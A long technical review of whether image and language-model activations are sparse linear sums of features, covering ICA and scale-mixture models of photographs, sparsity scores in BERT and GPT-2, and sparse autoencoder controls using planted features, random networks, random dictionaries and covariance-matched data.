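| Product of experts, four times as many filters | 1.49 | 1.58 |

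The larger dictionary helped substantially, and most of the improvement came from the first doubling. Even so, the four-times overcomplete model did slightly worse on small patches than a scale mixture with very few parameters and no sparse features. On large patches, where a single scale is less realistic, the two did about equally well.

The product of experts did best. It applies linear filters to the patch and multiplies a function of each filter's output, so the outputs need not be independent. Its lead may be somewhat exaggerated, because the estimation method tends to overestimate this model's likelihood and underestimate the overcomplete linear model's.

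### Which assumption failed

The evidence counts most clearly against the assumption that the coefficients are independent. The overcomplete model's coefficients were individually sparse, and adding directions improved the fit. Theis and colleagues attribute the remaining shortfall to the independence assumption, and suggest giving groups of coefficients a shared scale while keeping the linear dictionary.

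A comparison by Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013), in *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*, helps to separate the effect of the directions from that of the shared scale. They collected published likelihoods for several models:

| | Random whitened filters | Striped filters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coefficients | 2.7 bits per pixel | 2.9 |
| Coefficients with a shared scale | 3.05 | 3.17 |

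Adding a shared scale gained 0.35 bits with random filters and 0.27 with striped ones. Switching from random to striped filters gained 0.2 bits without a shared scale and 0.12 with one. These figures come from separate papers, so small differences between them may not mean much. Still, they suggest that the striped directions were real structure but mattered less than the shared scale. Sinz and Bethge (2008) had also found that contrast gain control, in which neurons scale their responses to the local contrast, can remove a significant part of the redundancy in images.

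Gerhard and colleagues tested these models by showing participants two mosaics of 64 patches, one cut from photographs and one made by shuffling the photographs' content in a way that was equally probable under the model. Once the patches were at least 5 × 5 pixels, participants learned to pick out the real ones for every model, so no model was right, including those with a shared scale. Models with a higher likelihood produced patches that were harder to tell from real ones.

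These experiments did not separately confirm linearity. A shared scale multiplies the other coefficients instead of adding a pattern to them, so a model that includes one only loosely fits the idea of a sum of separate contributions. Objects in photographs also hide each other, which addition can't describe exactly. But the models that improved most on ICA kept its linear filters and changed how the outputs varied together, so the experiments give much less reason to abandon linear directions than to abandon independence.

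### Denoising and receptive fields

A poor density model can still be useful for removing noise from photographs. This task requires a representation that separates image from noise, and a few large coefficients can do this even if they depend on each other. An overcomplete dictionary of oriented patterns remained useful in *Image denoising using scale mixtures of Gaussians in the wavelet domain*, which dropped the assumption that the coefficients are independent. The paper modelled each neighbourhood of coefficients as a Gaussian vector times a hidden multiplier. It computed the best linear estimate of the clean coefficient for each possible value of the multiplier, then took a weighted average of these estimates.

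The spherical model also didn't replace sparse coding as an account of receptive fields. It has no preferred directions, so it can't explain why cells in visual cortex prefer particular orientations, as Lyu and Simoncelli acknowledge. They suggest that radial Gaussianization better describes the retina, where cells adjust to local contrast and have no strong preference for orientation. In preliminary observations, they found that ICA or sparse coding can produce oriented filters when applied to radially Gaussianized images. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan describe later models that combine the two ideas in a hierarchy, with linear filters at the bottom and a further layer that coordinates their variances.

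## Direct measurements of sparsity in language models

Early work on sparse coding in language models judged a dictionary by how easily people could describe the texts that activated each direction. Such descriptions provide little evidence about whether activations are sparse sums of directions. Deng and colleagues tested that assumption quantitatively. They checked their measures on artificial data with known features, then compared language model activations with data that had no sparse features.

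### Four scores for a sparse code

Deng and colleagues used classical sparse coding rather than an SAE. Their algorithm alternates between improving the dictionary by gradient descent and recomputing the codes. To code an activation, it finds the dictionary direction that has the largest inner product with the activation, gives it a coefficient slightly below that product, and subtracts the direction multiplied by its coefficient. It then repeats these steps on the remainder until no further coefficient would be positive.

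They wanted a score that stays the same when all activations are rescaled, changes only slightly when the activations change slightly, and is close to k when k features are fully active. They tried four scores, the first two from earlier work.

| Score | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero count | Number of nonzero coefficients | Dropped: not robust, and too high on artificial data |
| Final loss | Squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients | Dropped: depends on the scale of the activations |
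| Average coefficient norm | Sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one | Kept |
| Normalised loss | Final loss divided by λ times the largest coefficient | Kept, and preferred as more robust |

Suppose an activation has coefficients 3 and 1 on two perpendicular directions, and λ is 0.3, a tenth of the largest coefficient (the ratio that worked best in their experiments). The average coefficient norm is 4/3, or 1.33. The normalised loss is also 1.33 if the reconstruction is perfect, 1.44 if the squared error is 1 percent of the activation's energy, and 2.44 if it is 10 percent. A code therefore can't get a low normalised loss just by leaving features out.

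### Calibration on artificial data

Deng and colleagues built the artificial activations from 1,024 random feature directions in 256 dimensions, with an average of *a* features active at a time. Each active feature had a random strength between 0 and 1, so the strengths added up to *a*/2 on average, which they took as the correct score. They added a little noise and fitted a dictionary of 2,048 directions to 16,384 activations.

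Both retained scores followed the correct value up to about 20 (40 active features) and then levelled off. Doubling the number of true features raised this limit to about 32, and doubling the dictionary size lowered it to about 16 at most. Halving or doubling the noise made little difference. In 64 dimensions, the scores were poor at distinguishing data with 20 active features from data without sparse structure.

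They also scored three kinds of data that are not sparse:

- Gaussian vectors with equal variance in every direction.
- Gaussian vectors rescaled so that their lengths follow a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution.
- Rademacher vectors, in which every coordinate is randomly +1 or −1.

Both scores clearly separated the sparse data from all three controls. The non-zero count did not reliably separate the sparse data from the heavy-tailed vectors, and the final loss did not reliably separate it from the Gaussian vectors. Deng and colleagues scaled all three controls to have identity covariance, so these comparisons don't show what happens when activations vary more in some directions than in others.

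### Scores for BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2

The first test on real models used token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words and word fragments before a network processes their context. The embeddings came from four small versions of BERT, three models trained on simple children's stories (TinyStories), and GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models. For every model, the normalised loss was much lower than for a standard Gaussian and within the range where the score had been accurate on artificial data. The loss rose with the dimension of the embeddings, but more slowly than the dimension. The codes explained over 90 percent of the variance.

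Some of the directions were easy to interpret. The three strongest directions for "season" in GPT-2 corresponded to television episodes, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

Deng and colleagues then ran the four BERT models on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and scored every layer. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. The normalised loss rose in the middle layers and fell towards the end. Deng and colleagues suggest that the middle layers detect many features and that the last ones keep only what is needed for the prediction.

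Deng and colleagues chose λ for each model so that the codes for these layers would explain at least 98 percent of the variance. λ ranged from 0.0027 to 0.01. Because the normalised loss depends on λ, differences between layers of one model are more informative than differences between models.

### Other explanations for a low score

Unequal variances can produce a low score without any sparse features. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect using Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, the embedding size of the smallest GPT-2 model, and a dictionary with two directions for each principal component, one for each sign. This dictionary reconstructs the vectors perfectly, and both scores equal the average sum of the coefficients' magnitudes divided by the average magnitude of the largest coefficient.

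| Variance of the nth component | Score |
|---|---|
| Equal for all n | About 180 |
| Proportional to 1/n | About 38 |
| Proportional to 1/n² | About 6 |

These codes use every principal component on every input, but their score still falls well below 20 when the spectrum is steep enough. The gap between the embeddings and a standard Gaussian could therefore come partly or wholly from covariance. A Gaussian with the same covariance as the embeddings would have been a fairer reference. Covariance could also explain the differences between BERT's layers, since variance could be more concentrated in the first and last layers than in the middle.

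Clusters and curved surfaces could also produce low scores. If activations formed a few thousand tight clusters, a dictionary with one direction per cluster would need only one active feature per input. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding latents, each active on a smaller arc, slightly reduced the training loss. A sparse code of this kind would not be evidence that activations are sums of separate features.

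A high score would also have been ambiguous. Deng and colleagues warn that their measures may work less well when true features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse data then looks approximately Gaussian. They calibrated the scores with four and eight features per dimension, whereas an SAE with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b has 28 latents per dimension.

The study's small scale also limits what it shows. The later-layer activations came only from BERT models, the largest of which has about 40 million parameters. Deng and colleagues also have to assume linearity and sparsity to treat the score as an estimate of the number of active features. Their results rule out activations that resemble an isotropic Gaussian, which is a much weaker conclusion than that the activations follow a sparse linear model.

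### Structure that remains after whitening

ICA, which Bethge and others applied to photographs, avoids the problem of unequal variances because it whitens the data first. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) explains that making the components as independent as possible is equivalent to making them as non-Gaussian as possible. ICA would therefore find no preferred directions in Gaussian embeddings.

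*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings. The ICA axes were far more non-Gaussian than the principal components, and many had a clear meaning. For example, "ferrari" had large values on one axis for cars and another for Italian things. When the researchers kept only the largest components of each word and set the rest to zero, ICA performed better on average at word analogies and similarity judgements than principal components or two other transformations. This is evidence of compressibility rather than exact sparsity, because the discarded components were small but not exactly zero.

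A search for non-Gaussian directions can find them in noise, but noise would not produce the same axes in separate datasets. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on embeddings for several languages and used translations only to match the axes. On one collection of embeddings, using the matched axes gave the correct translation for 19 percent of test words, compared with 1 percent using principal components. The axes also matched those ICA found in BERT's activations on whole sentences.

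Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, extended the method to the layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected a million activations per layer, rescaled each to length one, and measured excess kurtosis along three kinds of direction. The activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, had higher kurtosis along the decoder directions of public SAEs, and had the highest kurtosis along ICA directions.

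The ICA result is unsurprising because ICA selects non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because an SAE trained on Gaussian data could not have produced it. Fresh Gaussian vectors have no excess kurtosis along any direction, whatever their covariance. Variation in overall scale is also an unlikely explanation, because it would raise kurtosis in every direction and Liu and Han had removed differences in length. The sparse linear model predicts the observed pattern of high excess kurtosis along feature directions and almost none along random ones.

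This also helps explain why other researchers describe activations as Gaussian. *Expected Attention* (2025), a paper on compressing the information that a language model stores and reuses as it reads, finds that activations entering some parts of the network look roughly Gaussian apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. The sum of dozens of active features would look roughly Gaussian along most directions, including most individual neurons.

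Clusters could also explain the kurtosis, because a direction that separates a small cluster from everything else has heavy tails too. One component in Liu and Han's study had an excess kurtosis of 298 and responded to the word "after". Liu and Han also measured how many of the most recent tokens were enough to activate each component. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need fewer tokens, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Much of the strongest non-Gaussianity may therefore reflect which word the network has just read. Other components, such as one for the language of video games, depended on context, but whether their contributions add together can't be determined from their kurtosis.

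ICA can't test superposition either, because it returns at most d components. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) notes that ICA always returns the requested number of components, even if some contain only noise. In Liu and Han's study, human annotators gave usable labels to 142 of 150 randomly chosen components, which suggests that noise was not a large problem. But on unscaled GPT-2 activations, ICA met the strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. Rescaling the activations and allowing 5 percent of the components to remain unstable raised this to 10 layers, and the researchers used fewer components in the other two.

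### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer uses across a whole dataset. They add up each SAE latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70 percent and the others have 10 percent each, F is about 2.6. Lopes's ratio s is in the same family of entropy measures, but it is computed from the coefficients of one activation, whereas F is computed from each latent's share of the total activation across a dataset. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives Bereska and colleagues' measure of superposition.

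The researchers checked the method on 100 toy networks that compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. Estimates from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the networks' weights. In small networks trained to sort or reverse sequences, F stayed close to the number of neurons as the researchers removed dimensions, until performance collapsed. They think these tasks lack the sparse inputs that superposition requires.

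In an early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes. The paper's text gives an effective count, F, of 5,600 for this layer, but one of its figures shows about 10,000, or roughly 20 per neuron. F also depends on the SAE. In another experiment, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept growing if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks analysed in the same way, not as a literal number of features.

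F assumes that features are linear and contribute independently, so it can't test the sparse linear model. An SAE trained on isotropic Gaussian noise would probably use its latents about equally, because the noise has no preferred directions. F would then be close to the dictionary size, which would indicate heavy superposition in data without features. F also doesn't measure how many features are active at once, since a network could use 5,600 features with 10 or 1,000 active on each input.

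### Active latents in larger models

The best available estimate of the number of active features in Gemma-2-2b is an L0 of about 200, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found by comparing decoder overlap. L0 isn't directly comparable with Deng and colleagues' scores, because it counts weak and strong latents equally. If strengths were uniform between 0 and 1, as in the artificial data, 200 active features would correspond to a score of about 100. That is five times the highest value the scores tracked in 256 dimensions, although the limit might be higher in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

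*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee and Davies, 2025) instead uses the length of an activation to check how strongly an SAE's latents fire. If feature directions are almost perpendicular, the length of the coefficient vector should be close to the length of the activation. A large mismatch suggests that the latents are too strong or too weak on that input. An SAE variant based on this idea adds latents until the two lengths are close, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso observe that its L0 tends to be much higher than most researchers consider practical. The method assumes linearity and superposition, and it can't distinguish a few strong features from many weak ones that produce the same length.

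Latents also differ widely in how often they are active, which an average L0 doesn't show. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* ranked the latents of three TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2b by how often they were active. In the middle of the ranking, frequency followed an approximate power law with exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, and it fell faster among the rarest latents. The largest SAE had about 65,000 latents, with 256 active at a time. If the frequency of the nth most common latent were proportional to 1/n throughout, up to the maximum of one activation per input, the most common 1 percent of latents would account for nearly half of all activity. L0 would then depend heavily on a few hundred common latents and would be little help in judging whether the rest represent rare features.

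The SAE's one-pass encoder could distort all of these measurements. *DB-KSVD* (2025) tested an alternative by scaling up a classical dictionary-learning algorithm that alternates between finding codes and updating directions. It performed about as well as leading SAEs on standard benchmarks, which the paper suggests may be because both are close to the theoretical limit. That would make the encoder a less likely source of error. But both methods look for a sparse code, so they could also perform similarly because they share an assumption that the activations don't satisfy.

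## Controls with planted features, random networks and random dictionaries

A good score for an SAE on real activations could mean that the activations are sparse sums of features, or that activations without this structure would score well too. Controls help distinguish these explanations. In a positive control, researchers plant known feature directions in artificial data and check whether the SAE finds them. In a negative control, they remove something that a good score is supposed to depend on, such as the network's training, and check whether the score falls.

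### Planted features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions. The features were active independently and with similar strengths, 20 at a time on average. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct L0.

When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three SAEs were BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design whose first latents must also reconstruct the activation without the rest. These three explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity (the inner product of two directions of length one) above 0.8 with any latent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter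 constraint on the number of active latents.

An explained variance of 67 percent is only slightly higher than a random dictionary of this size would achieve on pure noise. Take isotropic Gaussian vectors in 100 dimensions and a dictionary of 3,200 random directions. For each vector, we choose the 20 directions with the largest inner products and use those products, suitably rescaled, as coefficients. By a rough calculation, this explains about 63 percent of the variance without any training. The three unsuccessful SAEs may therefore have learned little more than a set of directions that covers the space.

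In a second dataset, the most common features were active on one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four SAEs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages weight every feature equally, however rare. In this dataset, the most common 8 percent of features account for about 55 percent of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43 percent account for about 99 percent. TopK therefore missed most of the features in the dictionary but probably few of those present in a typical input. This failure is serious when searching for rare features but minor when summarizing common ones.

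Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would be harder, because real features are correlated. But their data are unusually crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. Even an encoder that used the true directions and chose the 20 with the largest inner products would get only about 7 right. If 160 of 73,728 random features were active in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, the same method would get about two thirds right. These are rough estimates for independent features, but they suggest that recovery could be easier in a large model than in this experiment.

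### Correlated and hierarchical features

*SynthSAEBench* plants 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and makes them depend on each other. About two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a feature can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. For example, "dog" could be the parent of individual breeds. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, to reflect the expectation that a language model has more features than any SAE has latents.

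The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to its direction. It scores the detector by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects. A perfect detector scores 1. Matryoshka SAEs, the best design, reached about 0.88. Logistic regression, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. The features are therefore easy to read from the activations, and the difficulty for SAEs is finding them without labels.

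Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but recovered the planted features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, like the coding algorithm of Deng and colleagues, so they search for a sparse code more thoroughly than a one-pass encoder. With fewer dimensions, the features overlapped more, and matching pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because it used accidental overlaps to improve the fit. Stronger correlations between features also increased explained variance while slightly lowering F1.

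Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark. With an L0 of 100, the TopK SAE explained 95 percent of the variance, and the average planted feature had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with its closest latent. The Matryoshka SAE explained 84 percent, and its average similarity was 0.38, the worst recovery of the four. *SynthSAEBench*, however, ranks Matryoshka first in recovery among the designs it tested. Korznikov and colleagues average recovery over the planted features, while the benchmark averages over at most as many features as there are latents. Rankings of SAE designs on planted data evidently depend on such choices.

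These experiments support both earlier warnings. SAEs can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features, and a failure to recover them does not refute the sparse linear model, which was true by construction here. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the bottleneck to the SAEs and their training rather than to the hypothesis. This is right for its own data, but in a language model, poor results could come from the SAEs, a failure of the hypothesis, or both. To distinguish these causes, researchers would also have to plant violations of the hypothesis, such as a dense component, and find a score that responds to them.

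### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
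- the same, but with the trained token embeddings
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a noise control, which has the trained weights but receives fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding

They scored interpretability automatically. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. It then reads other texts with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether the latent was active on those tokens.

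In the larger models, the trained and randomised versions scored similarly, while the noise control scored near chance. Explained variance followed the same pattern and was often far lower for the noise control than for any other version. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably worse than the trained ones.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that separated trained from randomised models. For each latent, they took the texts that activated it most strongly and computed the entropy of its activation over distinct tokens, which is higher when the activation is spread over more tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise, so most of their latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

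### Does the sparsity come from the text?

A network with random weights gives a high interpretability score when run on ordinary text, while a trained network run on noise gives a score near chance. The score therefore depends more on the input than on what the network has learned.

At the embedding layer, text alone can produce sparse activations. Each activation depends only on the current token, and Pythia models have about 50,000 distinct tokens. A dictionary with one direction per token therefore reconstructs every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, even if the embeddings are random. The SAEs in this study had 64 latents per dimension, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for Pythia-6.9B. Only the larger SAEs had enough latents to give every token its own. This could help explain why random networks scored better at larger sizes, although Heap and colleagues suggest only the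 more general explanation that latents become more specific as SAEs grow.

Later layers could preserve this structure. If x is a sparse sum of directions and a layer multiplies it by a matrix W, the result is a sparse sum of the transformed directions with the same coefficients. Layers with a ReLU don't preserve sums exactly, but in a small example from Heap and colleagues, sparse structure was still visible after the data passed through a random two-layer network.

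Random networks might also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian data through a random two-layer network, then trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs. For the same explained variance, SAEs needed much less activity on the sparse inputs than on the Gaussian inputs. The difference was small for the outputs, and the network had made the Gaussian data easier to code sparsely. They found a similar improvement with pretrained word vectors.

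That improvement could have less interesting explanations. A random matrix gives the outputs unequal variances in different directions, which makes even Gaussian data easier to reconstruct from a few directions. The main sparsity measure, the ℓ1 norm divided by the square root of the ℓ2 norm, also falls when all coefficients shrink, so a network that shrinks its inputs could appear to make them sparser unless the data are rescaled. Heap and colleagues also tried other measures. They leave open whether preservation or amplification matters more in random transformers.

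But the input can't explain all the structure that SAEs find. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because many of its concepts are rare and correspond to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare or correspond to anything simple in the input.

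The sparse linear model describes the distribution of activations, and it can be true of a random network, so these results don't count against it as a description. But researchers who want to know what a network has learned have to exclude the sparsity inherited from the text. They could do this by comparing trained and random versions of the same network and looking for properties that only training produces, such as the increase in token entropy.

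Other researchers reacted to the study in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4 SAEs, blamed the evaluation methods and expected latents from random networks to be much worse. A commenter pointed out that the paper's sampled latents from random networks all detected single tokens, and that such latents are the easiest to describe because "activates on this token" is a complete description.

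The thread also quotes a similar control from Anthropic's first SAE paper, published in 2023. An SAE on a random one-layer model had many single-token latents and others that responded to arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers could not make sense of this second group and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. I therefore don't read the result of Heap and colleagues as showing that trained and random networks have the same features, and they don't claim that it does.

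### Dictionaries with random directions

Another kind of control keeps the trained network and restricts the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3-8B and two layers of Gemma-2-2b, with 32 latents per dimension, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- *Frozen decoder.* The feature directions stay at their random starting values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
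- *Frozen encoder.* The directions that determine when latents activate stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- *Soft-frozen decoder.* Each feature direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

They used four tests: explained variance, automated descriptions, probing and editing. Probing measures how well the single best latent predicts a property of a text. Editing measures how well changing latents edits a fact. For example, an edit might replace the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French.

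In the headline results for Gemma-2-2b, the best restricted version for each measure scored close to the trained SAE, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The restricted versions differ between measures. The table covers BatchTopK SAEs in layer 12, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
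| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The strictly frozen decoder came close on probing but was much worse at reconstruction and editing. On interpretability, the soft-frozen decoder scored almost as well as the trained SAE, while only about 30 percent of the latents with a frozen encoder scored above 0.7. Across models and layers, with three training runs each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

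The editing score also has a high floor. It averages success at changing the intended fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one restricted SAE had an explained variance of 0 and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, while the fully trained SAE scored only 0.527. Since even a failed SAE scores close to the trained one, a small gap on this test in Llama is weak evidence about random directions. The same is true of layer 19 in Gemma, where all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51. Layer 12 is more informative, and there the soft-frozen decoder does match the trained one.

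### How random is a soft-frozen decoder?

A cosine similarity limit of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues argue that the direction is still essentially random after such a turn, because an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions. They chose the limit after noticing that the directions of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE stay close to their starting values early in training, when explained variance has already reached 0.80.

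That calculation shows that no latent can align closely with an arbitrary feature, but it doesn't rule out substantial partial alignment. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 by turning 37 degrees towards it. If it starts from the closest of the 73,728 random directions, it can reach about 0.67. Both values are too low to count as recovery in the planted experiments, but they are around 30 times the similarity of two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is typically about 0.02.

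With a limit of 0.95, which lets each decoder direction turn by at most 18 degrees, the soft-frozen decoder explained 69 percent of the variance. A strictly frozen decoder with the same kind of starting directions explained 43 percent, and a trained one explained 85 percent. Most of the difference between a random dictionary and a trained one therefore comes from the first 18 degrees of turning, so the soft-frozen SAE is better described as partly trained than as random.

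In a sparse autoencoder with random decoder directions, the encoder is still trained. Probing and automated description scores depend on when latents activate, which the encoder determines. A trained encoder can respond to a real feature even if the matching decoder direction points mostly elsewhere, so these two scores can stay high without showing that random feature directions are as good as learned ones.

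Freezing the encoder tests this more directly, and its probing score of 0.64 is well above the chance level of 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that some of tens of thousands of latents will correlate with any given concept by accident. But when *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width (131,072 latents) and a similar average L0, the random encoder did much worse than the original at matching symbols across datasets such as libraries of formal proofs. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since 11 percent of the random latents never activated in the sample used to set the threshold.

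### Weak metrics

The controls with random networks and random dictionaries both suggest that common scores are affected by more than feature recovery. Chanin (2026) checked this in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* on planted data from *SynthSAEBench*, using 35 SAEs of known quality and a perfect SAE that used the true feature directions and strengths.

Probing did best. Its scores mostly rose with the similarity between learned and planted directions, but they saturated. With 16 latents per probe, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99 percent accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A trained and a restricted SAE could therefore get the same probing score even if their dictionaries really differed.

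Two other benchmark scores failed. One measures whether removing latents stops a probe from relying on a misleading correlation. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other measures whether removing latents damages the probe for one class without affecting related classes. At its standard setting, it barely correlated with the similarity of directions. On Gemma-2-2b, both scores worsened during training when the tests removed 500 latents.

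Metrics for SAEs trained on image models have similar problems. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared metrics on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. One metric, CKNNA, dropped for random activations but was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

Korznikov and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, calling their results a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs. They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE also train the three restricted versions and report the gap on each metric. I think this is good advice, as long as researchers report the strictly frozen decoder separately from the soft-frozen one.

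### Controls matched for covariance

None of the comparisons so far shows how much of a score comes from covariance, which can be a great deal. In a vision model studied in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first principal component had 96 percent of the variance. An SAE left only 1.3 percent of the total variance unexplained, but 34 percent of the variance outside that component. Gaussian data with the same covariance would have the same dominant component, so an SAE could also score well on that data largely by reconstructing that component.

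Korznikov and colleagues froze SAE decoders with random directions, drawing some uniformly and others from a Gaussian with the covariance of the activations. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the BatchTopK SAE explained 43 percent of the variance with uniform directions, 57 percent with covariance-matched ones and 85 percent with trained ones. As a rough indication for language models, covariance alone therefore provides a third of the apparent benefit of learning the dictionary. The true share could be higher, because random draws are unlikely to give the best dictionary one can build from the covariance.

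Few studies train SAEs on covariance-matched Gaussian vectors. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did so for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. In layer 11 of SigLIP, SAEs trained on real activations left 9.6 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.6 percent for SAEs trained only on Gaussian vectors and 14.0 percent for SAEs with random decoders.

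Reconstruction in this layer therefore gives almost no evidence of structure beyond covariance. But the test is weak, because the trained SAEs averaged 223 active latents for 768 dimensions. In a layer of DINOv2, they had 552. SAEs with so many active latents should reconstruct almost anything well. The SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors also used more active latents than those trained on real activations, so equal sparsity would probably have widened the gap between the two.

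Li also tested individual latents. He matched latents by direction across SAEs from different training runs. He then removed a latent's contribution from the activations and compared the effect on the encoder's output with the effect of removing its match. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer, but none did when the second SAE had a random decoder.

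This test separates trained from random dictionaries far more clearly than the scores used by Korznikov and colleagues, but the random decoders had almost no chance of passing. Two latents can agree this closely at the layer where the removal happens only if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. The closest of 6,144 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically reach only about 0.13. SAEs trained on Gaussian vectors are the more demanding control, because they can learn directions that reflect the covariance.

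The most useful version of this control for testing the sparse linear model would use a language model and a much lower L0. Researchers would train one SAE on the activations and another on the matched Gaussian vectors, with the same L0, and measure each SAE's error on held-out data of the type it was trained on.

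## What the unexplained variance contains

Under the sparse linear model, only small, unstructured noise should remain after subtracting the active features. SAEs on language models often leave 15 to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and this residual, which some papers call dark matter, has structure. A large residual could mean that the sparse linear model is wrong, or only that the SAE is too small or poorly trained. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have studied how the residual changes with SAE size and what predicts it.

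### An error that levels off

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs is a power law plus a constant. For a fixed number of active latents, k, it has the form

FVU = A·n^(−α) + B

Here n is the number of latents, and A, α and B depend on k. The first term shrinks as the SAE grows, and B is the error floor. The fit gives a floor of about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128. With a million latents and k = 32, the FVU is 0.36, and the floor accounts for more than half of it. Halving the remainder would take about 70 times as many latents.

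Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, because a large enough SAE can reconstruct anything. They added the constant because the formula fitted much worse without it. They hypothesize that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that reconstruction of the less structured ones improves more slowly as the SAE grows. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs on 768-dimensional Gaussian noise with k = 32. The exponent α was 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. Doubling the number of latents therefore reduces the error by 3 percent on noise and by 16 percent on activations.

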